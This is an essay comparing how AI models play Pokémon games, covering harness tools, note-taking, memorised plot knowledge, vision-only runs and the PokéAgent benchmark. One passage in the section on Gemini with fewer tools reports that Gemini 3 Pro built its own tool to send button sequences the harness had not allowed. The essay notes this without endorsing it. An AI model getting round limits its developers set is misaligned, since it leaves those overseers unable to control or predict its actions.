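Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had written down what characters in the game said, whether or not it mattered, and two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and 10 files sorted into folders, including a folder of lessons from its failures. One lesson was that the bag holds only 20 items, so Claude should throw out what it doesn't need before entering a cave. Another was that in mazes of spinning floor tiles, where you enter determines where you end up. A third was that a certain wall was solid along its whole length, which would save Claude from testing it again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had spent hours retesting walls.

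The contents of these files are better evidence than their number, because the rules for notes changed too. Bradshaw, citing a document by Hershey, reports that 3.7 Sonnet could create any number of files, which usually hurt its performance, while Opus 4 had a single file that the harness created for it. Anthropic doesn't specify in its post which rules applied to the two models it compares, so the harness may explain some of the tidiness.

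Anthropic also reports results from a task outside games, using the same setup for each model. In BrowseComp, an agent must find obscure facts on the web, and long searches force it to compress its history. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its budget for compaction, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. That a larger budget did not help Sonnet 4.5 suggests some of the gain came from choosing better what to keep, though the newer models may simply search better.

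### Silph Co.

Claude Opus 4.5 took 29,000 steps to reach the Silph Co. building and then more than 50,000 to get through it. To progress, the player needs the Card Key, which lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of one of the building's many floors. Claude spent weeks checking and rechecking the floors. According to Bradshaw's friend, it treated items on the ground as worthless and mostly failed to notice them. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It eventually picked up the key, though viewers couldn't tell why.

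Claude's poor eyesight was part of the problem, but the harness partly compensated with the text label, which marked the spot as holding either a character or an item. A player who had searched every floor without success would normally go back and check each labelled spot. Claude's belief about items kept it from doing this, so the main failure seems to be strategy. Poor memory prolonged the search, because Claude couldn't keep track of which parts of the building it had already covered.

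Opus 4.7 had trouble in the same building for a different reason. It mistook a door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the Card Key. It limited the delay by giving up and doing something else, and it solved the problem when it came back.

Between Silph Co. and the mansion, sound notes helped Opus 4.5 play well. It got through the Safari Zone, which viewers had dreaded, in about 8,000 steps by searching systematically. It left behind the Gold Teeth, an item the player trades for the move Strength, even though it had mentioned them earlier. When it later needed Strength to push boulders, it used its notes to go straight back for the teeth.

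### Cinnabar Mansion

Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps on the next obstacle, Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others, including barriers that are out of view. To find the way through, a player has to know which barriers were open, press a switch, look again and work out what changed. Opus 4.5 could not link the switches to the barriers, and it kept writing wrong conclusions into its notes. Bradshaw's friend thought it found the key to the next gym more or less by chance.

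This looks like a failure of reasoning that became permanent because of bad notes. If Claude records the wrong effect for one switch, its next observation seems to contradict the game's rules, and it has no easy way to tell which of its notes is false. A simple program like the one in Park and colleagues' game, which listed what the model had already learned, might have helped a great deal, but nobody tried one.

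Claude could also have made the errors because it saw poorly and misread whether a barrier was open. Opus 4.6 provides some evidence against that as the main cause. It still had serious trouble seeing, according to the same account, but its whole journey to Victory Road, including the mansion, took about 30,000 steps. With one run per model, some of the difference between models may be luck.

### Victory Road

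In Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto floor switches to clear the path. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Each later puzzle had more tiles to try, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch.

A viewer who commented under the post remembers it differently. He says that Opus 4.6, and he believes even 4.5, noticed that one tile looked different from the others. It usually mistook the tile for an item, and it tended to ignore items, or dismissed it as decoration. Sometimes it recognized that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It once noted what a switch looked like, which helped with the following puzzles until Claude deleted the note while tidying its files. It also thought of finding the right tile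 before pushing anything, but then a ladder or something else would distract it.

The viewer's account of the Opus 4.6 run is more convincing than that of Bradshaw's friend, who admits to not having followed the run closely. The viewer describes particular events, and a model that couldn't see the switches at all could hardly have written a useful description of one. The viewer is unsure about Opus 4.5. Counting how often each model mentioned the tile in its transcripts would settle the matter.

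The two accounts may also be more closely related than they seem. Bradshaw's friend had noticed that when Opus 4.5 was near what it thought was its goal, it tended to see things it was looking for that weren't there. Evidently, what these models report seeing depends on what they expect. A blurry impression of an odd tile is enough to notice a switch only if the player is looking for one, so better eyesight and a better plan would each have helped.

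### How Opus 4.7 got through

Anthropic advertised Opus 4.7 as able to take in higher-resolution images, in an announcement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026). On the stream, the model saw the switches in Victory Road without using the new zoom tool, but the tool helped it read the arrows on the floor of the Team Rocket Hideout.

The stored screenshots sometimes helped. In Cerulean City, Claude walked past the Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, because it thought the blue roof meant a shop. When it later reached a building labelled "Mart", it looked back at its screenshot and worked out that the earlier building, labelled "Poké", was probably the Center. All the models mistake the Center for a shop at first, because they rely on memorised knowledge of later Pokémon games, where shops have blue roofs.

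The puzzles were hard for Claude even when it could see the switch. In one of them, the switch's position was in both its notes and its screenshots, and it still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. But it wrote down the solutions it found, which let it solve the same puzzles again quickly when it had to.

Opus 4.7 was also quick to try something else when it got stuck, which commenters saw as both a strength and a weakness. It helped within a puzzle, but Claude often left caves it could have finished and lost time travelling between unfinished tasks. Like Opus 4, it went to get Flash for the dark tunnel, but the trip was unnecessary because the harness was already highlighting the walkable tiles there.

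Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky. The move Dig lets a player escape from a cave, which resets the boulder puzzles inside. Earlier models had used it when confused, losing hours of progress. When Opus 4.7 acquired the item that teaches Dig, none of the Pokémon in its full team could learn it, and it later threw the item away to make room. One viewer thought this was lucky, but another thought Dig would only have slowed Claude down, because it could repeat its puzzle solutions from its notes.

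Claude needed a couple of attempts to beat the Elite Four and the champion. After narrowly losing to the champion, it remembered to buy healing items before trying again.

### What one finished run can show

Each model's entry in the table is based on only one main run, so Opus 4.7's success is weak evidence of how reliably it could finish the game.

The failures are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic reset the game when it released a new model. How far a model got therefore depended partly on how long Anthropic left it running. Opus 4.5 had been in Victory Road for only about two weeks when its run ended. It had already escaped from two places where viewers had given up on it, and it might have escaped again.

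But patience alone does not explain the result. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* originally claimed that random button presses had once finished the game, but its author withdrew the claim after learning that people had intervened in those attempts. Commenters pointed out that purely random play would take an extremely long time, because it would have to get through many bottlenecks and could throw away things it needed.

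Nobody has run the older models in the newer harness, so it is unclear how much of the progress since 2025 comes from the models. Removing the critic and the hints from the harness made the task harder, while the zoom tool, the screenshots and the longer button sequences made it easier. One viewer thought the zoom tool helped less than an apparently minor change that let Claude press A several times in one step during menus and dialogue. Claude could then run away from random battles in fewer steps, which left more of its context window for the puzzles.

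Longer sequences also make step counts misleading. Another commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, even though it used fewer steps. Comparisons with the first runs are safer when the gap is very large. The prediction-market page *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* records that in an early run Claude reached the town before Mt. Moon after 5,000 to 5,500 steps and left the cave at step 21,496. Opus 4.5 needed about 1,000 steps for Mt. Moon, and a change in how steps are counted is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

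Published accounts disagree about how long the winning run took. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, says that Opus 4.7 took about 112,000 steps over multiple months. The LessWrong account gives the same number of steps, also over multiple months, for Opus 4.5's time in Cinnabar Mansion alone. The LessWrong version is much more likely to be right, because the stream's counter stood at about 230,000 while Opus 4.5 was stuck in Victory Road, which is high enough to include 112,000 steps in the mansion.

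Cotra's figure fits badly with the 325 hours (about two weeks of continuous play) that Bradshaw gives for Opus 4.7's whole run. Together they imply roughly 345 steps an hour, compared with about 250 for 3.7 Sonnet and 140 for Opus 4. Cotra says she had AI models do much of the scoring of her forecasts, and one of them may have attached the mansion's figure to the wrong run. That is a guess, but readers can check her figure against the run's step data, which the LessWrong post plots by milestone.

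Hours are a better measure than steps, though they also depend on how fast the model runs. Opus 4.7 took 325 hours, about 12 times the 26 hours usually quoted for an average human player. The 26-hour figure probably overstates how well people do, since it comes from a website where players report their own times, and those who gave up are less likely to appear.

Claude also started with some knowledge of the game, as if it had read walkthroughs. Later versions recalled the general plot, the rough locations of some cave exits, and which floor of Silph Co. holds the key. This helped them decide where to go next, but they seem to have memorised little or nothing about how to solve the individual puzzles, where they lost most of their time. One reader asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the game. The reply was that if Anthropic were going to do that, it would probably have done so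 earlier, and that the improvement looked gradual. Bradshaw saw some reason to suspect such training only with the next completion, when Claude Fable 5 finished the remake FireRed from screenshots alone.

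## Pokémon from screenshots alone

In its launch post for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness", whereas earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with helpful tools. According to the caption of a time-lapse video, Claude played from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. FireRed is a 2004 Game Boy Advance remake of Pokémon Red, with the same region and largely the same plot. A month before the announcement, Opus 4.7 had needed state text, highlighted tiles and a zoom tool to finish Pokémon Red.

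Anthropic did not publish the harness or explain what "minimal" meant. It did not say how Claude kept records over a run far too long for its context window, or whether the game paused while Claude was thinking. The post also omits the number of steps, hours and tokens, the cost, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts is the most important omission, because without it readers can't tell how reliable the result is.

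### The baseline from 2025

A year earlier, models could barely play from raw screens. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on ten games from the 1990s. The models received screen images and a short description of the controls and the goal, and could keep written notes. The rules banned text describing the game state, visual overlays and tools. The score was the share of each game completed, which a program estimated by matching the screen against images from video walkthroughs.

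The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.48%. It reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way into Kirby's Dream Land, and none in the other nine games. On Pokémon Crystal, GPT-4o scored 0.9% and the other four models scored zero. Slow responses were part of the problem in action games, so Zhang and colleagues also tested three games in a version that paused until the model responded. Gemini's score rose to 1.6%, but only because the same 4.8% was averaged over three games instead of ten.

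Some failures were basic. In a Zelda game, the models saw that the door was at the bottom of the room and kept pressing down wherever the character was standing. In Doom II, GPT-4o overwrote its notes on where it had been, then walked back and forth between the same areas. The scores slightly understate the models' ability, because each model played each game once and the harness ended runs that made too little progress toward the next checkpoint.

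These results are now old. An April 2026 copy of Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard still lists only the original five models, so it has no Fable 5 score for comparison. *AtariBench* (2026) tests newer models, though not Fable 5, on 20 Atari games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest among these models. But on 16 of the games, the researchers could also test programs trained specifically for each game, and those programs came first on 14.

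### An independent run to the first badge

In July 2026, Qingze Hu tested part of Anthropic's claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Hu, a Pokémon fan, wrote a harness of about 800 lines and published it with the full logs.

1. The harness sent Claude one screenshot and Claude's own notes.
2. Claude used one of two tools. One pressed buttons, and the other replaced the notes with a new version.
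3. After a button press, the harness waited for the picture to stop changing and took the next screenshot.
4. After every 20 turns, Claude wrote a summary, and the harness deleted the rest of the history, including the images.

Claude had no state text, map, pathfinder or critic model, but its prompt contained some lessons from earlier failures. In one of Hu's previous runs, a small model had written in its notes that it could not move in any direction, then treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns. Hu therefore told Claude to treat its notes as guesses. He described the notes as free-form, but later pointed out in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* that his prompt had suggested recording location, objective, team and lessons learned.

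Claude won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, when it had taken 6 hours and 45 minutes and cost $73.50. He had used a Chinese fan translation of the game, which probably made the text harder to read.

This is a single run, and it covers only the opening of the game. It ended on the road to Mt. Moon, before any of the places where earlier models got badly stuck. Hu goes too far in concluding that, at this pace, finishing the game was a question of budget and not of capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also won early badges, with more help, and then never won a fourth.

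Hu's estimate of the cost of a full game is shaky too. He reported that 2,000 turns advanced the in-game clock by 19 minutes, compared that with the 25 hours a person needs, and predicted tens of thousands of turns and a cost in the low thousands of dollars. His ratio actually gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800. The clock reading is also odd, because he says the game ran in real time throughout a session of nearly seven hours. In *The Brave Wanderer*, he later put the same progress at about 10% of the main story, which would imply 20,000 turns and about $735.

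Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that Fable 5 finished FireRed in about 50 hours of gameplay in Anthropic's run. It is unclear where she got this figure. Anthropic's post gives no duration, and Hu found no public first-hand statement about the run by anyone at the company. As a rough check, the 10% estimate implies that the whole game would take just under 70 hours at Hu's pace, so 50 is believable but unconfirmed.

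### Knowing the plot in advance

Hu found in the logs that Claude had described events before they happened in the game. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Claude noted that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It also planned to go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. Claude did not receive the parcel until turn 219. Hu had instructed Claude in the prompt, under the heading "CRITICAL RULE", not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games.

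The parcel is the strongest evidence, because Claude could not have read the item's name off the screen. The rival's choice is weaker evidence. In these games the rival picks the Pokémon with an advantage over the player's, so a model could predict the choice from that rule without remembering this scene.

Hu's third example conflicts with his own table. He says that at turn 1,725 Claude recognised a trainer on Route 3 by his famous line about shorts and tried to recall his team. But the table has Claude winning the first badge at turn 1,785, and the game doesn't let the player onto Route 3 without it. Either one of the turn numbers is wrong, or Claude was facing someone else and remembered the wrong trainer. The quotation also comes from a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is all that Anthropic's service returned, whereas the notes are Claude's own output.

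Hu argues that no prompt can switch off this kind of knowledge, since a model needs some of it even to recognise a health bar. Claude followed the rule in one sense, because it trusted the screen whenever the screen conflicted with its memory. But the rule can't work as an experimental control, because it doesn't remove the knowledge whose effect Hu wanted to measure.

The same thing happened in August in Pokémon Sapphire, which is set in a different region. Hu, in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, reports that Claude won the first badge at about turn 1,110, for $50.23, and had reached the second gym leader by the 2,000-turn limit, for a total of $93.87. At turn 539, before entering a forest, it predicted that it would meet a villain and a researcher there. Before fighting the first gym leader, it also wrote down the series of errands that comes after that gym. Yet it misidentified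 the game throughout as Ruby, Sapphire's companion version, which suggests that it took the route from memory and never checked which version it was playing.

Claude needed 38% fewer turns to earn its first badge in Sapphire than in FireRed, but this doesn't show that it plays Sapphire better, because Hu had changed the prompt between the runs. He left the contents of the notes entirely to Claude and removed the advice to press only one to five buttons at a time. Claude's average rose from 3.34 button presses per turn to 4.26. If those averages also apply to the turns before the first badge, Claude needed only about 21% fewer presses in Sapphire. The Sapphire result, like the FireRed one, comes from a single run.

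### What a walkthrough can supply

A player can learn from a walkthrough what to do next, where to find an item, which characters to talk to and what type of Pokémon a gym leader uses, and so wander much less. This knowledge could easily explain why Claude went straight to the shop for the parcel.

A game guide can't tell the player which tile the character is standing on now, or whether the last button press worked. The models in *VideoGameBench* had probably also read guides to Zelda and Pokémon, since Zhang and colleagues warn that guides to almost every game are online, but they still walked into walls. Something else must have improved between those models and Fable 5, most likely the ability to see the screen and connect it to actions. Hu's harness also gave the model more time than the one in *VideoGameBench* did, which may explain some of the difference.

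Claude used both kinds of skill on Route 1 in FireRed. A ledge blocked its way north, so it tried one spot after another until it found the gap. It then noted that ledges can only be crossed downward, and it never got stuck that way again. Any guide contains the rule about ledges, but Claude had to find the gap on the screen. Its slowest stretch came when it knew exactly where it was going. After clearing the trainers in Viridian Forest, it took about 700 turns, over a third of the run, to reach the next city. Hu doesn't say how Claude spent those turns, apart from catching a Pikachu.

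In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu ran K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the same harness, game version and limit as Fable 5. K3 also predicted the parcel and the rival's choice, but not the layout of the maps. After 2,000 turns it was partway through Viridian Forest, about where Fable 5 had been at turn 700. So knowing the outline of the plot isn't enough to play as quickly as Fable 5 did.

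Hu attributes the difference to Fable 5's memory of the maps, but K3 may be a weaker model, and it kept worse notes. While rewriting them, K3 left out that it had already delivered the parcel, so it walked back to the starting town to do the errand again. This took roughly 470 turns, about a third of the gap between the two models.

K3 recovered from this mistake because it inferred from already having two Pokémon that the opening scene was over and its notes were wrong. A walkthrough can't make this inference for a player, but knowing what should happen next can help the player notice sooner that something is wrong. Memorised knowledge probably explains little of how a model moves through a room and somewhat more of how quickly it recovers from errors.

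Claude had learned much of the game's plot in training, whereas a child has to learn it by playing. This weakens Cotra's suggestion that Claude learns the game more efficiently than a ten-year-old, which she bases on a comparison of Fable 5's playing time with the child's, after allowing for the child's much larger brain.

### Taking the walkthrough away

Hu's first attempt at a control was Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese and with Fable 5. In 763 turns, during which the game restarted from the beginning three times, Claude never got across the first route. Hu thinks Claude remembered Crystal only in outline. But Crystal is a famous game with plenty of guides, and his evidence for this poor memory comes from the same failed run he wants to explain. He later proposed quizzing models on details of the games to measure their memory separately from their play.

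His second attempt used Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game with almost no guides that Claude could have read. The table compares this run with the FireRed run. Hu estimated the human playing times.

| Over 2,000 turns | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text produced, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
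| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |

Claude made about a third of the progress while writing much more. At turn 456 it stood in front of a building it thought looked like a Pokémon Center, but walked on. More than 1,000 turns later, a character gave it an errand at the Pokémon Center, and it never connected the errand with the building it had seen. It was better at recovering in battle. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan, trained its team and won the rematch.

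Hu concludes that Claude owed half its fluency in FireRed to guides, but these figures don't show that the share was half. As he admits, the new game starts in a much harder maze, so losing the guides may have hurt Claude's play less than the table suggests. Losing them may also have hurt it more, because the new game wasn't entirely new to Claude. It has FireRed's battles and one of its buildings, and Claude recalled that the building had doors with passwords in the original.

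A cleaner test would rearrange FireRed's map while keeping the graphics and rules the same, so that memory of the original map becomes misleading. Hu has called this his next experiment but had not posted it as of 9 September 2026.

Two altered versions of the game would be more informative than one. The first would keep the maps but move the items and change the order of the errands. The second would keep the plot but flip every map left to right and change directions in the dialogue to match. A flipped map is just as long and just as hard for a player who has never seen the original, so a harder maze couldn't explain a slowdown. If Claude slowed down only in the first version, it had been relying on its memory of the plot. If it slowed down only in the second, it had been relying on its memory of the maps. If it played both as quickly as the original, memorised knowledge would explain little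 of its success. Each version would need several runs.

A model can rely less on prior knowledge in a completely unfamiliar game, such as the grid games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3. But if it scores low, we can't tell whether the cause was not knowing the plot, the maps or the rules, because it lacked all three.

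## Gemini and GPT with more help from the harness

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built the harness that Gemini 2.5 Pro used to finish Pokémon Blue in May 2025. The Claude stream had inspired his own, Gemini Plays Pokémon, but he thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

### What the harness took over

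On every turn, Joel Zhang's program took a screenshot, drew a grid over it and sent it to Gemini along with facts from the game's memory. Gemini then chose a button to press or handed the problem to a specialised agent. Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), the project's information page, describes the main parts listed in the table. The last column gives the work each part took off the main model.

| Part | What it did | What it replaced |
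|---|---|---|
| Grid and tile data | Described position, party and map in text | Reading small pixel art |
| Minimap | Filled in as Gemini explored, and reached Gemini as text | Remembering the layout and the unexplored areas |
| Pathfinder | A second copy of Gemini planned routes through difficult areas | Planning a route in the middle of everything else |
| Boulder Puzzle Strategist | Another copy worked through sequences of pushes in Victory Road | Solving the boulder puzzles during normal play |
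| Guidance Gemini | A critic reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next | Noticing that it was stuck |
| Summaries | Replaced the history about every 100 actions | Keeping the whole run in the context window |

Gemini perceived the game mostly through text. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's technical report, notes that Gemini played roughly as well when it received no picture at all. The text labeled doorways, ladders, cave entrances and parts of puzzles, so Gemini never had to spot the switches that delayed Claude in Victory Road. We therefore learn almost nothing from the run about whether Gemini could play from a screen.

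The minimap also prompted Gemini to explore, because the unexplored areas stood out. Gemini got lost when it returned to Mt. Moon after exploring it once, and one viewer suspected this was because the finished map had no blank areas left to lead it the right way.

Joel Zhang added the strategist agent for a single set of puzzles, the boulders of Victory Road. Gemini could sometimes solve them without it, so the agent seems to have made an existing ability more reliable. But it was Zhang who recognised that these puzzles needed separate treatment, and he was still changing the harness during the first run. He says he never gave specific hints, except when he told Gemini to talk to one character twice to get a key. Adding an agent for one set of puzzles is hard to reconcile with that claim, even if the agent's instructions contained no solutions.

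Some weaknesses remained despite this help. Once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history and made fewer new plans. It also played worse when its Pokémon were low on health or had few uses of their moves left. Google's researchers called this "agent panic", and PC Gamer quotes their observation that Gemini would stop using its pathfinder for long stretches. The Decoder had taken Gemini's use of the specialised agents as a sign that it could tell routine situations from complicated ones. If it had that ability, the ability failed when its Pokémon were in danger.

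### Four completions without a ranking

Other runs soon followed, including several by OpenAI's models on a stream called GPT Plays Pokémon. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) gives the times for Gemini, and TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives the figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Game | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
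| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 406 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not named | 173 hours |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 steps, over 15 days |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 steps, about 7 days |

GPT-5's seven days come to about 168 hours, nearly the same as Gemini 3 Pro's time, although TechRadar treated GPT-5's step count as a world record that Claude and Gemini were not close to. GPT-5 took a step every 93 seconds on average, compared with about every 25 seconds for Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 may have thought for longer, pressed more buttons per step, or both. The steps are probably the model's decisions, since a pace every minute and a half would be odd, but TechRadar took them to be the character's own paces.

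Hours are also a flawed measure, because they can include server downtime. Joel Zhang later raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal, and a reader in alphabetting's discussion *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* quotes him as saying that the newer model was often overloaded and lost long spans to downtime. If the clock keeps running during outages, the total depends on Google's servers as well as the model. The time for Pokémon Blue also depends on the run. PC Gamer reported in its headline that Gemini took more than 800 hours, which is probably the time for the first run, when the harness was changing. The 406-hour figure is probably for the second run, in which Zhang had promised not to intervene unless a system fault left Gemini permanently stuck.

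The harnesses also differed. According to Karten and colleagues, GPT's harness supplied tile colours and left the model to build its own minimap, while Claude's marked the walkable tiles and included a pathfinder. All three projects paused the game while the model reasoned. The models' prior knowledge of the game differed too. One viewer thought the first Gemini run got much further than an early Claude run because Gemini started with knowledge of the way out of Cerulean City, past a tree that the player can cut down.

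The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is the least flawed, because both played the same game on the same stream. GPT-5 needed 64% fewer steps and a little under half the time. How much of that improvement came from the model depends on what changed in the harness between the runs. Joel Zhang asked viewers not to treat his project as a benchmark.

### Gemini with fewer tools

Around March 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue again, this time with a harness comparable to Claude's. The harness no longer included the minimap, the tile data or the ready-made agents for routes and boulders, according to notes on the stream, which are almost the only public record of the run. Gemini could still write Python scripts to find paths.

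This run is better evidence of what the model can do than the May 2025 run, because Gemini itself had to recognize that routes needed a separate tool, write it, and presumably supply it with an accurate map. As in the MiniGrid experiments, though, the model no longer had to plan each walk once the script existed. Claude had a ready-made tool for moving to a chosen place, so it is debatable whose harness was lighter.

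A model that can write code can also get around limits that the developer sets. In the Crystal run, the harness did not allow the complicated button sequences needed to rename a Pokémon. Gemini 3 Pro used a feature for defining new tools to create one that sent these sequences, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. A list of a harness's tools at the start of a run may therefore leave out tools that the model adds later.

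### The PokéAgent Challenge

An obvious remedy is to give several models the same harness. *Research Notes*, an informal account of running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, started from Hershey's basic harness, but its author kept adjusting the prompt. Karten and colleagues did this more systematically with the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference that they have since turned into a permanent benchmark. More than 100 teams entered. One track tests two-player battles, and the other tests how quickly an agent can play through the start of Pokémon Emerald.

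Battles last about 20 to 100 turns, and each player knows only part of the other's team. The organisers supplied two kinds of baseline. One was a language model with a harness that turned the battle into text and could search a few moves ahead. The other was a set of programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error toward a reward) on millions of battles, some played by humans and some between programs. Teams that built on those trained programs took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments, and one of them, PA-Agent, won under the first generation's rules. FoulPlay, which won under the latest rules, used a conventional search program that guessed the opponent's hidden team from how the battle went.

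None of the leading entries relied on a language model's reasoning. This was partly because of the time limits, as language models often ran short of time and either fell back on simpler methods or lost. The organisers later added a ladder with almost unlimited time, where every model used the organisers' harness. On that ladder, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimated 91% chance of beating a random opponent from the pool, GPT-5.2 had 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 70%. The pool contained only language models, so these figures can't be compared with the trained programs' results against people.

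Karten and colleagues also compared the battle ratings of 16 models with their scores on 49 ordinary benchmarks. The benchmarks seem to predict battle ratings somewhat, but not very well. The correlations averaged 0.45 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.77, although with so many benchmarks and so few models, one high value could easily be luck. The researchers call the two nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, which is too strong given the average correlation.

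The other track is closer to the long streamed runs. An agent has to pass 15 milestones, ending with the first gym leader, and the game keeps running while it thinks. Of 22 teams with valid entries, six finished. The table compares some of them with human players and the organisers' own harness.

| Player | Method | Time to first badge |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | | 18 min |
| Heatz (first place) | Trained networks, based on programs that a language model wrote | 40 min |
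| Hamburg PokéRunners (second) | Reinforcement learning | 1 h 15 min |
| Average human | | 1 h 22 min |
| Anthonys (third) | Language model with a conventional pathfinder | 1 h 29 min |
| Deepest (fifth) | Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools | 2 h 4 min |
| Organisers' harness | Gemini 3 Flash | About 2 h 24 min on average |
| Organisers' harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

The winner took more than twice as long as the top speedrunner but half as long as the average person. It used a language model mainly in preparation.

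1. A language model split the task into subgoals, such as leaving the house, and wrote a test for each that a program could check.
2. It wrote a program to reach each subgoal. When a program failed, the model read the logs and revised the program or the subgoal. The programs could ask a small vision model about the screen, for example whether a dialogue box was open.
3. Once the programs worked, the team trained neural networks to imitate them, then improved the networks by reinforcement learning.

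The finished networks ran faster than the programs, and they found shorter routes and skipped unnecessary battles. The language models succeeded at building a game-playing system, but this isn't evidence that a language model can make thousands of good decisions in a row, because the networks made the decisions during the race.

Deepest's language model needed 649 steps, compared with 1,608 for Heatz's, but took three times as long. Which team ranks higher therefore depends on whether steps or time are measured, even when the game and the rules are the same. Deepest gave its agent a guidebook with advice for each milestone, including which starting Pokémon to pick, and pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise.

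The organisers also varied the harness. Without one, the strongest models made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in dialogue. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, given the same basic game tools, lost track of the run over thousands of decisions and often misjudged how far they had got. These agents already had a map and a pathfinder, so they probably struggled because they lacked the rest of the organisers' harness, which stored discoveries, checked whether each objective was really complete and reviewed the play when the agent got stuck.

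Karten and colleagues conclude that models need a harness with modules for perception, memory, planning and action to make any progress. That was fair for models from early 2026, but it is already out of date, because in July Claude Fable 5 won the first badge of FireRed with Hu's much simpler harness. The game and the test conditions differed, so the two results don't show how much help the newer model still needs to play quickly.

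The organisers' claim that their critic sets their harness apart is also weak. Gemini's harness had a critic by June 2025, although the organisers describe the streamed projects as loops with no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions. They also say that reviewing the play prevents small mistakes from growing into panic, but Google's researchers saw panic in both Pokémon Blue runs.

The challenge is therefore a partly fair comparison. It fixes the game, the milestones and the clock, and it tests five models in one harness. But a shared harness can suit one model better than another, and the test ends at the first gym. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs showed that performance up to that point is a poor guide to the rest of a game.

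### A harness that the model revises

In 2025, one viewer of the streams suggested that the model should build its own harness and correct its own weaknesses. Another doubted that current models understood their flaws well enough. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the idea in *Continual Harness*, motivated partly by Joel Zhang's experience with Gemini. He had spent months watching it fail and changing the harness by hand, and the paper reports that in the hardest stages Gemini had begun to revise its strategy itself through its long-context memory.

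Continual Harness has the model do the engineer's job. Karten's blog post, also titled *Continual Harness*, says that the harness began the Pokémon tests with no memories, no hand-made tools and no help designed for the game. It then alternates between playing and revising. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) also singles out this cycle as its main feature.

1. The model plays for a while with the harness as it stands.
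2. It reviews the record of recent play and looks for what went wrong or could be reused.
3. It edits the harness. It can store a fact as a memory, save a working procedure as a skill, define a subagent for a recurring job, or change its own instructions.
4. It goes on playing from the same point in the game, with the new version.

The last step matters because many methods for improving an agent restart the task after every change, which isn't possible in the middle of a long game or a real job. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't need to change, since the harness can store whatever the model learns.

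*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a general-purpose version of this system that adds some protection against bad edits. It records what prompted each edit and what the edit should achieve, keeps old versions so that it can undo edits, and does not change the basic prompt. This might have helped Claude with its false notes in Cinnabar Mansion, although the model would still have had to work out which edit was wrong.

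In an Emerald example on the *Continual Harness* project page, the agent repaired its navigation skill, lost a battle to its rival and wrote a memory of the defeat. It then changed its approach to training so that the whole team gained experience. The harness let the agent make this lesson a lasting part of its instructions and tools.

*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, measured the gain from a closely related method called AutoEvolve. Gemini 3.1 Pro played for 24 hours with each of five harness configurations. The harnesses the model built for itself matched or beat an expert's harness in efficiency for about the first 80% of the benchmark. Starting with a harness from an earlier run made early progress up to 20% faster, but if the model could no longer revise that harness, performance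 fell as the game got harder.

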